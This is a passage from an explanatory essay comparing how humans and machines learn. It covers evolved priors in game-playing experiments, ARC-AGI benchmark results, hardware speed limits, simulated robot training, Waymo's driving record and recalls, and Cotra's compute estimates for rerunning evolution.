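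| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading objects, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As in the previous row but one, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual clues about objects removed | 20 | 40 |

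Players benefited from knowing what a key or a spike is, but two more general expectations helped them more. They expected anything that stood out from its surroundings to be worth investigating, and things that looked alike to behave alike. Without any visual clues, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25.

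The learning program could not solve this larger game, so the researchers made similar changes to the simple one. Hiding the identity of objects, adding decoys and disguising empty space did not significantly affect the program's performance. When similar things no longer looked alike, it needed nearly twice as many actions. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which is built to treat matching patterns as having the same meaning. The program thus did worse only when the game violated the one relevant assumption built into it. However, the average action counts cover only successful runs, so they might not show whether a change made the program fail more often.

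The players were adults who had learned some of what they knew, such as that keys open doors. The experiment therefore measures the effect of everything a person brings to a game, including but not limited to the evolved prior. Dubey and colleagues point out that the most useful expectations are also the ones infants show earliest. Babies have a basic notion of objects by two months and start to group things by similarity at three to five months. This order fits the idea that the most valuable knowledge is innate or learned very early, but the order alone can't show which.

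Strong expectations can also mislead players. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, went straight to the princess, and ended the game without finding rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### The Bitter Lesson

Dubey and colleagues took their results as a reason to build prior knowledge into learning programs. Sutton gave the opposite advice in his March 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation had beaten methods based on human knowledge by a wide margin. Chess programs designed around how people understand the game lost to programs that relied on massive search, and Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

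Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge usually helps at first. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and hand-written knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that stop it from using the extra computation. He would build in only methods that can discover the world's complexity on their own, and he names search and learning as the two methods.

Within days, Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that the winning methods contain a lot of human ingenuity, such as the design of convolutional networks. Marcus had made a similar argument about AlphaZero a year earlier. Sutton himself mentions convolution in his essay as one of the few assumptions that modern networks still use, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as built-in knowledge.

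A table of piece values gives a chess program ready-made conclusions about a position, so the program plays worse wherever the table is wrong. Tree search gives it a method for reaching conclusions, and the results improve with more time. Sutton's history is good evidence against relying on built-in conclusions, but much weaker evidence against building in methods, because every success he describes needed some built-in method. Faster computers could not easily have found those methods by blind search.

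Sutton's essay also explains which methods won, but it gives no reliable way to tell in advance which assumptions will keep helping as computers improve. For the evolved prior, its argument is strongest against copying an adult's knowledge into a machine. If the genome mainly specifies ways of learning, copying those would fit Sutton's advice. Marcus rejects the idea that evolution offers a way around prior knowledge, because evolution itself builds prior knowledge into animals.

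### Puzzles that assume only core knowledge

A high score at Go shows little about how well a program learns, because designers can achieve one with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. The AI researcher François Chollet made this argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) and proposed measuring how efficiently a learner turns its priors and experience into new skills. A fair comparison between people and machines must therefore specify the assumed priors. Chollet's test, ARC (now called ARC-AGI-1), assumes only core knowledge of the kind Spelke describes: objects, goals, counting and simple geometry.

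Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, no larger than 30 by 30 cells. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by making objects fall or deleting everything except the largest shape. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid, and each puzzle has a different rule. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores stayed below 20% until 2024. ARC-AGI-2, introduced in 2025, combines rules in more complicated ways.

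ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games that have no instructions and no stated goal. It scores each level by the number of actions a system takes, compared with people who are also playing for the first time. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the formula:

score for a level = (human actions / AI actions)²

A system that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 1%. It gets no bonus for beating the baseline, and it has unlimited time to compute between actions. The score therefore directly measures sample efficiency and ignores most of the computation.

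When the ARC-AGI-3 test came out, people could solve all 135 games and no leading model scored above 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Nine months later, the best models were close to the human baseline. The table combines reports from The Decoder, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. In the foundation's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other setup also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next.

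| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup | With reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, whereas Dubey and colleagues' program needed more than a thousand times as many actions as people. The model is the same in the last two columns, so the difference between them comes from memory rather than knowledge.

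### Which priors solved them

ARC-AGI-3 limits what a player needs to know, but these models had all learned from enormous amounts of human data before they saw the games, and they used much more than core knowledge to play them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes how Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra writing game mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to plan its moves.

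Some of this prior may also be knowledge of similar puzzles. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic could have trained Opus 5 on games in the style of ARC-AGI-3, whose format was already public. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results are some evidence for that suggestion, but they don't show what Anthropic used for training.

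Software built around a model can supply another kind of prior. The Decoder reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, helped by a hand-built program, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Such a program contains the sort of built-in knowledge that Sutton warned about. More general help worked better. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. MuZero plans in a similar way, but with a learned network instead of readable code. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games. That score is somewhat inflated, because Fable 5 replayed any game on which Opus 4.8 had scored below 80, and only the better result counted.

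Seeing the objects in a game may be as hard for a machine as planning what to do with them. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception is the main obstacle in ARC-AGI-3, which fits the trouble people had when Dubey and colleagues hid the objects. Its system, built on an open Qwen model and running without internet access, scored 16.5% on the hidden games. The winner of the competition's first milestone prize had scored 1.2%, and the best offline entry reached 72.56% by the end of the competition.

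Networks trained from scratch have done well on the older puzzles. These networks are thousands of times smaller than the leading language models, so their priors are easier to identify.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Main source of its prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20% | 4% | Symmetries in the design, preference for short descriptions |
| Simplified Tiny Recursive Model | 50% | 8.3% | One small network used repeatedly, altered copies of puzzles |
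| Cognizant's transformer | 76% | 17% | Two-dimensional layout, altered copies of puzzles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | Pretraining on human data |

The systems were not all tested on the same puzzles, so small differences in their scores mean little. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has about seven million parameters, improves its answer by passing it through the same network many times. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) simplified it and raised its scores slightly. Training went through the puzzles 100,000 times, another case of a machine using speed to get more out of a small amount of data.

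*Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (Cognizant, 2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters that took just over four hours on a single processor to train and produce its answers. Its designers preserved each grid's two-dimensional layout and trained the network on altered versions of the example puzzles. If these include rotations or new colours, for example, the network can learn that such changes leave the rule intact. Much of ARC-AGI-1 therefore seems to need only a modest prior about grids.

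The same network's score fell to 17% on ARC-AGI-2, while Opus 5 lost only seven points. A prior about grids apparently helps less when a puzzle combines several rules, although better design can still raise scores considerably. Faisal reports that another network trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, reached 35.69%. Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model won the 2026 competition with 91.25%, using open-source AI and no internet access. The previous year's winner, NVARC, scored 24.03% by training a small pretrained language model on large numbers of artificial puzzles.

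Training from scratch on ARC still involves human knowledge, because people wrote the training puzzles with core knowledge in mind. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, which doesn't use those training puzzles. For each puzzle it has to solve, it trains a new network of 76,000 parameters to find a short description of that puzzle, including the grid to be completed. The design treats most rotations, reflections and changes of colour as equivalent. These few assumptions were enough for CompressARC to solve a fifth of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles without training on any other puzzles.

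## How much faster machines run and what limits the gain

A processor's clock ticks about ten million times as fast as a neuron fires, yet the AI models of 2026 write only tens to thousands of times as fast as a person types. Machines get through so much experience mainly because many copies can run at once. Running many copies works very well when a computer can generate the experience, as it did for AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess, and less well when it must come from the physical world.

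### Neurons and transistors

The ten-million figure comes from philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), excerpted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Bostrom compares a neuron's peak of about 200 firings a second with a microprocessor's 2 billion clock ticks a second. Nautilus reaches the same ratio by comparing 1,000 firings a second with 10 billion arithmetic operations a second.

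Most neurons fire far less often than that. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* estimates from the brain's energy use that neurons fire 0.1 to 2 times a second on average. A neuron needs 1 to 4 milliseconds to recover after firing, which limits it to between 250 and 1,000 firings a second.

| What is compared | Brain | Computer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's peak firing rate and a processor clock | 200 a second | 2 billion a second | 10 million |
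| Limit set by recovery time and a processor clock | 250–1,000 a second | 2 billion a second | 2–8 million |
| Average firing rate and a processor clock | 0.1–2 a second | 2 billion a second | 1–20 billion |
| Speed of signals | up to 120 m/s | 300 million m/s (light) | 2.5 million |

The third row is a poor guide to speed, because a neuron that has been silent for ten seconds can still respond within milliseconds. A better measure is the number of steps the brain can take one after another, which Bostrom puts at no more than about a hundred for anything a person does in under a second. The brain compensates by having billions of neurons work at the same time. It is therefore quick at recognising a face, a task it can divide into many parts, and slow at long division, where each step depends on the result of the one before.

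### Why models are not ten million times as fast

One clock tick completes only a tiny part of a step in a large network. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* works through the delays on Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor from 2020 that ticks 1.41 billion times a second:

1. Reading a number from the nearest store of memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350.
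2. Even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks.
3. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.
4. A language model with 100 layers needs about 200 of these in a row, which takes 20 milliseconds, or 28 million ticks.
5. The result is one token. The model needs that token before it can start on the next, so it writes about 50 a second.

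Ordinary services still run at about this speed, but specialised chips have become much faster. The next table gives speeds for a single user and assumes a clock of 2 billion ticks a second. The number for Claude Opus 5 comes from *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, which also reports a more expensive fast mode about 2.5 times as fast. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) gives the speed of OpenAI's model on hardware from the chip company Cerebras. Artificial Analysis measured the speed of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Cerebras запустила трильйонну AI-модель Kimi K2.6 із частотою 1000 токенів на секунду*. The last row is for the CS-4, a machine that Cerebras (2026) announced in August.

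| Model | Tokens per second | Time per token | Clock ticks per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, standard | 52.8 | 19 ms | 38 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | up to 750 | 1.3 ms | 2.7 million |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 1.0 ms | 2.0 million |
| GPT-OSS-120B on the CS-4 | over 4,400 | 0.23 ms | 450,000 |

Some systems predict several tokens ahead and check them together, so one pass through the network may take longer than the third column suggests. Even in the fastest case, the machine takes hundreds of thousands of ticks per token.

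The newsletter article *Cerebras* explains that memory is the main bottleneck. A chip has to fetch the model's parameters again for every token, and most AI chips keep them in separate memory. Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer and stores the parameters on it, in memory that is about 1,000 times as fast but takes up much more space. A large model still must be spread over several wafers, and passing a signal from one to the next takes at least two microseconds, or 4,000 ticks.

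A person who types quickly writes about one word a second. If a token is three-quarters of a word, Opus 5 writes 40 times as fast and the CS-4 about 3,300 times. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour of any kind carries only about 10 bits of information a second, although the senses take in at least a billion. English text holds roughly one bit per letter, so at four letters per token Opus 5 produces about 21 times as much information a second as a person, and the CS-4 about 1,800 times as much. The gain on a whole task may be smaller, because models often write long working notes that a person would not need.

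Reading is different because the whole text is available from the start, so a chip can process its words in parallel. Erdil notes that many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 3 hours and 20 minutes, 1,200 times as long.

Future hardware could be much faster. In the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an engineer who works on AI chips proposes giving every weight in a network its own multiplying circuit, and estimates that such a network could run one to two million times as fast as the brain. A model with 175 billion weights would need 310,000 times as many of these circuits as one H100, the A100's successor, contains. Another participant objects that a chip with enough circuits for a whole brain would cover about two square kilometres.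 Light takes over three microseconds to travel one kilometre, so the chip could not keep a common clock faster than about 300,000 ticks a second. Splitting the network over many small chips would avoid the common clock, but signals would still have to travel between them.

### Childhoods and geological time

A machine with a million-fold gain in serial speed would get through twenty years in about ten and a half minutes. It would still need a thousand years to get through the billion years of experience that Moravec thought the brain contained.

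| Gain in serial speed | 20-year childhood | 600 million years since the first neurons | A billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 1 year | 30 million years | 50 million years |
| 1,000-fold | 7.3 days | 600,000 years | 1 million years |
| 1 million-fold | 10.5 minutes | 600 years | 1,000 years |
| 10 million-fold | 63 seconds | 60 years | 100 years |

The speeds in the first two rows are close to those of language models when they write. At those speeds, a machine could fit a human education into between a week and a year, if it learned as much from each moment as a child does. Replaying evolution in sequence would take far too long, but an artificial search could use short simulated lives, run many of them at the same time, and use better feedback than natural selection had. If the search were blind, a million-fold speed-up would make up for only about 20 missing bits.

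### Many copies of one learner

Higher serial speed reduces the time needed to complete a chain of steps in which each depends on the last. Parallel computing lets more of these chains run at once, but it doesn't make any one of them finish sooner.

Unlike pupils, copies of a program can merge what they learn. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that synchronise every hour, after which each has what any of them learned. Marblestone told Patel that an obvious disadvantage of the brain is that nobody can copy it or read and edit its connections. In the usual way of training a network, each copy starts with the same weights and works through different examples. The computer averages the changes that the copies compute, applies the average to every copy, and repeats. Merging gets harder if the copies train separately for a long time, because they may come to store the same knowledge in different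 places. Bostrom similarly says that sharing memories directly requires a common format.

Adding copies also brings diminishing returns. Averaging over more examples gives a more accurate direction for the next change to the weights, but the network still has to make many changes in sequence. In 2018 Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that an approximate rule describes this for many tasks:

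number of updates = S × (1 + C/B)

B is the number of examples in each update, S is the smallest number of updates that could be enough, and C is a constant that depends on the task. If B equals C, training takes 2S updates. If B is nine times C, training takes 1.11S updates but uses five times as many examples in total. Adding copies cannot bring the number of updates below S, so after a certain point only faster serial steps shorten training.

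### Robots that practise in simulation

Walking is the clearest case of a physical skill that machines have acquired through fast simulated practice. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Nvidia simulated 4,096 copies of a four-legged robot on one graphics processor. The copies shared a single network, which learned to cross uneven ground in about 20 minutes. The amount of practice follows from the training settings:

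- The network made 1,500 updates. Between updates, each robot took 24 steps of a fiftieth of a second.
- Each robot therefore lived for 1,500 × 24 × 0.02 = 720 seconds, or 12 minutes.
- Together, the 4,096 robots practised for 34 days, which is about 100 days of experience per hour of real time.

Each simulated robot ran slower than real time, taking 20 minutes to simulate 12 minutes of activity. The 2,500-fold gain came entirely from running many copies in parallel.

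By December 2025 the method also worked for humanoid robots. Younggyo Seo, Carmelo Sferrazza and colleagues trained walking controllers for the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1 in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card, again with thousands of simulated copies. The controllers then worked on the real robots.

A simulator never matches a real robot exactly, so engineers give each simulated copy slightly different friction, weight and motor strength, and push it at random moments. A controller that works on thousands of these varied copies will probably work on the real robot. This technique, called domain randomisation, depends on human knowledge because engineers choose what to vary and by how much. If they don't think to include loose gravel or a worn gearbox, the controller gets no practice with it.

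Handling objects has been much harder. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, using about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The real hand completed only 20% of the hardest scrambles and 60% of easier ones. In 2025 Toru Lin and colleagues used simulation to train a humanoid to grasp objects, lift boxes and pass things from one hand to the other. The real robot succeeded in about half to four-fifths of attempts, depending on the task.

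Contact probably explains the difference. A walking robot touches the ground with a few hard feet, and a small error in the simulated force rarely makes it fall. A robot hand touches an object at many changing points, where a small error in simulated friction or softness can determine whether the object slips. The fingers also block the cameras' view of these points, and most robot hands have a poor sense of touch.

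Some of the best recent results in handling objects have therefore come from practice on real robots. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its model π*0.6 had made espresso drinks for a full working day and folded unfamiliar laundry in new homes. The model had learned from demonstrations, human corrections and its own attempts. A company can run many robots in parallel, but each one collects experience only in real time.

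Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that even millions of hours of demonstrations have not taught robots to do complex, open-ended work. Yet people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. If a person can do useful work through the same motors and cameras, the hardware cannot be the only obstacle. The person brings a partly inherited understanding of objects and a lifetime of using hands.

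### What has to happen in real time

When a task includes waiting for the physical world, faster computing shortens only the rest. If thinking takes T, waiting takes W and the machine thinks s times as fast as a person, then:

total time = W + T/s

Suppose a biologist spends ten days planning and analysing an experiment and another ten days waiting for cells to grow. A machine a million times as fast would do the planning and analysis in under a second, but the cells would still need ten days, so the project would finish only twice as fast. Running a hundred experiments side by side would help, unless each one depended on the result of the last. Robots have the same problem, because their limbs and cameras cannot keep up with a controller that reacts in a millionth of the usual time.

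A fast learner can also use up its data. Suppose a company trains a model on all the text it has, 10 trillion tokens, in 60 days. At that rate, the 200 million tokens that Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood last less than two minutes. After the 60 days, the company needs new text, which people write at human speed.

Computers can make new practice material if they can also check the answers. Patel describes how companies have a model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, then train it on the attempts that pass. Faster machines can produce more training data this way, but only if the model already succeeds occasionally. If one attempt in a million is correct, a thousand attempts have only a 0.1% chance of including a correct one. Companies therefore also pay experts in each field to write worked examples, which again arrive only as fast as people can write them.

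### Twenty hours and 271 million miles

Driving shows what a large amount of machine experience can achieve and where it falls short. Patel estimates that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 600 miles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel by the end of June 2026, according to its safety page. That is about 450,000 times as far as the teenager. Waymo (2026) says its software has also driven billions of miles in simulation.

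Even counting a teenager's 16 years of general physical experience, Patel thinks Waymo and Tesla needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. The gap is smaller when calculated from Waymo's own mileage. A 16-year-old has been awake for roughly 93,000 hours. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's driverless miles come to 9 million hours, about 100 times as many. Adding two billion simulated miles brings the ratio to about 800. Many of those miles came after the cars were already good enough to drive alone, so they don't measure how much experience the software needed to become competent. But the estimate leaves out the years of testing with a person behind the wheel.

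The result is a safer driver than the average person on city streets. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than people would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Its human benchmarks leave out freeways. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. It covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people. Both comparisons include drunk, tired and distracted drivers in the human average. In the institute's study, Waymo's cars also spent much of their time on slow streets, which probably made their crashes less severe.

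Serious crashes happen too rarely for any driver to learn from their own. In Waymo's cities, human drivers are involved in 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have one about every 400 years. By Waymo's figures, its own cars had about three in 271 million miles. The whole fleet would have to drive for years before engineers could tell from serious crashes alone whether a software change had helped. Simulated crashes give an answer sooner, if the simulation includes whatever would have caused the real ones.

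Most driving simulators learn only from what the company's cars have recorded. In February 2026 Waymo introduced one built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds and was pretrained on a very large and varied set of videos. It can simulate situations the fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado, an elephant, or a flooded suburban street with floating furniture. But three months later Waymo had to recall its cars because on faster roads they might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. A simulator that can produce floods helps only if engineers choose to include the right ones and score the car's response correctly.

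Roadworks on freeways have caused more lasting trouble. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, 16 years after the project had begun to aim for them. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", as Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, reported. The following year's failures came in two waves:

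- In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the cause as a failure to recognise the zones, a misplaced priority on avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo updated all 3,871 affected cars by June 29.
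- Between October 1 and November 6, eight more cars entered closed lanes. Waymo tightened its limits on where the cars could go, and three more did the same thing on November 9, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways on November 11. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that another car had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. On November 20 it was still working on a permanent fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury.

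The incidents show a benefit and a risk of running identical copies of the same software. Waymo could correct nearly 4,000 cars in two weeks, which no taxi company could do with human drivers. But the shared software also caused seven cars to make the same mistake on one day. Human drivers have different weaknesses, so one unusual arrangement of cones is unlikely to fool them all.

Besides freeway closures, the cars had trouble with other situations that people find easy. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* mentions a CNN analysis from June 2026 that found hundreds of alleged incidents, including robotaxis driving into oncoming traffic and active crime scenes. Waymo replied that most were isolated cases. A teenager's 20 hours of practice cannot have covered such situations either. New drivers manage them because they already know what cones, workmen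 and police officers are for. They learned most of that in childhood, though an inherited interest in people and their intentions probably helped.

One of the November recalls concerned a failure closer to core knowledge. In May a Waymo car correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic by hand, but once passing vehicles hid the officer, it stopped obeying the signal, drove on and hit another vehicle. Wood and colleagues' chicks first kept track of an object behind a screen when they were only days old, whereas Waymo's cars had driven hundreds of millions of miles and still needed a software update, which the company completed on November 6.

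## The cost of running evolution again

The most direct way to give a machine an equivalent of the evolved prior would be to simulate evolution. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated that this would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Ajeya Cotra worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy and wanted to forecast when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Evolution was one of her six reference points, or anchors, for the computation such a system might need. Her estimate does not include how long the simulation would take. Run in sequence, it would take 600 years even at a million times natural speed.

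### Where the figure comes from

Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the computation that all nervous systems performed in a typical second:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The first factor is based on the assumption that neurons first evolved about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which Cotra rounded to the nearest power of ten.

For the second factor, Cotra assumed that the typical animal was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny roundworm. The nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, so she allowed 10,000 FLOP per second for each worm. Estimates of the number of nematodes alive today range from 10²⁰ to 10²². She used 10²¹, which gives a total of 10²⁵ FLOP per second. The seven billion people alive in 2020 would add 7 × 10²⁴, nearly as much as the worms. But people have existed for only a tiny part of the period, and small animals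 were probably numerous throughout it.

Both numbers in the second factor are very rough. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) lists published estimates ranging from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second even for the human brain, which scientists have studied far more closely than most. The calculation also counts only neurons. Cotra acknowledged that simulating the DNA of the earliest animals might take more computation than simulating their few nerve cells. She expected engineers to improve on natural selection, but did not lower the figure of 10⁴¹ to reflect this, partly to make up for such omissions.

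### The lifetime and genome anchors

The lifetime anchor counts only the inner loop. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, uses 10²⁴ FLOP. The evolution anchor is 10¹⁷ times as large. This ratio roughly measures how much computation it took to produce the evolved prior, but not how much the prior helps a learner.

Cotra multiplied the lifetime figure by about a thousand, for several reasons. GPT-3 had already been trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text. According to a comparison she cites, human-made devices tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts. A machine might also need extra computation to make up for not inheriting what babies do. She then ruled out amounts of computation that companies had already tried or could easily have afforded, which raised her median estimate to 10²⁸.

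The genome anchor assumes that engineers could search over compact descriptions of a brain, as evolution did, instead of over all its connections. It treats each of the genome's 750 million bytes as one adjustable parameter. Each trial is a simulated life of about five years, during which the model runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. With one life per parameter, the total is:

7.5 × 10⁸ lives × 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second ≈ 10³³ FLOP

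Cotra's median is 3 × 10³³, because her rule for training data calls for somewhat more than one life per parameter.

She doubted that researchers could soon build such a system. It would perform millions of operations per parameter at each step, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks, and nobody knew whether gradient descent could search such a space. Shuvaev and colleagues later took a small step in this direction with their g-networks, but these generated networks for recognising digits and photographs, not for learning new skills.

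Cotra also applied the anchor to a mouse, whose genome is about as large as a human's. On that basis, training a mouse-sized model to pick up new video games would have cost only about $2 million in 2020. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn games within minutes, which she took as evidence against the anchor. The models that matched people on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 provide little support for it, because they had learned from human data first and almost certainly have far more than 750 million parameters.

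### How far away 10⁴¹ is

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. By Cotra's figures, the animals of the past together performed that much computation in 50 seconds, and rerunning all of evolution would take 2 × 10¹⁴ times as much.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in computation for training leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, closing the gap would take:

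log(2 × 10¹⁴) / log 5 ≈ 20.5 years

The next table applies the same growth to all six anchors. Three of them assume a network roughly the size of a human brain and differ in how long it must work on a task before anyone can tell whether it did well. The weights are the probabilities Cotra gave each anchor for 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight | Years from Grok 4 at fivefold growth |
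|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2 |
| Brain-sized network, tasks of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 6 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 10 |
| Brain-sized network, tasks of hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 11 |
| Brain-sized network, tasks of months to years | 10³⁸ | 15% | 16 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 20 |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

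Companies may have trained larger models without publishing the details, but a run ten times as large would shorten each wait by only about 17 months. A slowdown in the growth of training runs would change the waits more. Epoch AI attributes about a third of past growth to longer training runs, and expects that this source of growth might run out around 2027. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate a rerun of evolution is 36 years away.

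Either projection requires enormous changes in hardware. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, each of which performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At full capacity, it would need about two trillion years to run evolution again.

### Simulating the world as well as the brains

What a neuron does depends on what reaches the animal's senses, so a rerun of evolution must also simulate an environment. The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised this objection, and Ahuja and Schmidt use two of his examples to estimate how much computation the environment would add. A computer that can run the video game Minecraft performs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, so running it for 10¹⁶ seconds takes 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A supercomputer that simulates the atmosphere would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP over the same period. Both amounts are negligible compared with 10⁴¹ FLOP.

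However, these figures cover one computer, while the simulation contains 10²¹ animals. If engineers used as much compute for the environment as for the brains, 10²⁵ FLOP per second would provide one Minecraft-capable computer for every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface. If that is enough detail, the environment only doubles the total compute. If every worm needed its own computer, the total would rise to 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. At the extreme, the blogger meanderingmoose estimated that simulating every relevant atom would take 10⁶⁰, using an unexplained factor of a million for everything other than people.

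Nobody knows how rich an environment has to be for intelligence to evolve in it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, think it unlikely that the best environment for this would copy nature as closely as possible. They suggest designing a world that rewards abstract reasoning and problem solving instead of fast reflexes.

### A ceiling from sunlight

Erdil proposed treating the whole Earth as a computer with a limited energy supply, which avoids the details of animals and environments. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At the temperature of outer space, the planet's 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year would allow about 10⁴⁷ erasures. Erdil then reduced this figure greatly, because the Earth is warmer than space, living things compute far less efficiently than physics allows, and most sunlight contributes nothing to evolution. The result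 was 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the efficiency of the human body and got a ceiling of about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP and a best guess of about 2 × 10³⁷, both below Cotra's figure. The ceiling is hard to reproduce from their description. A person who uses 100 watts and whose brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second gets 10¹³ FLOP per joule. At that rate, a billion years of the Earth's energy would yield 4 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP. That is about two million times their ceiling, so the difference must come from other assumptions in their model.

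A simpler check suggests that Cotra's estimate is at least physically possible. At the same efficiency, 10²⁵ FLOP per second would use one terawatt, about 1% of the power that plants capture through photosynthesis.

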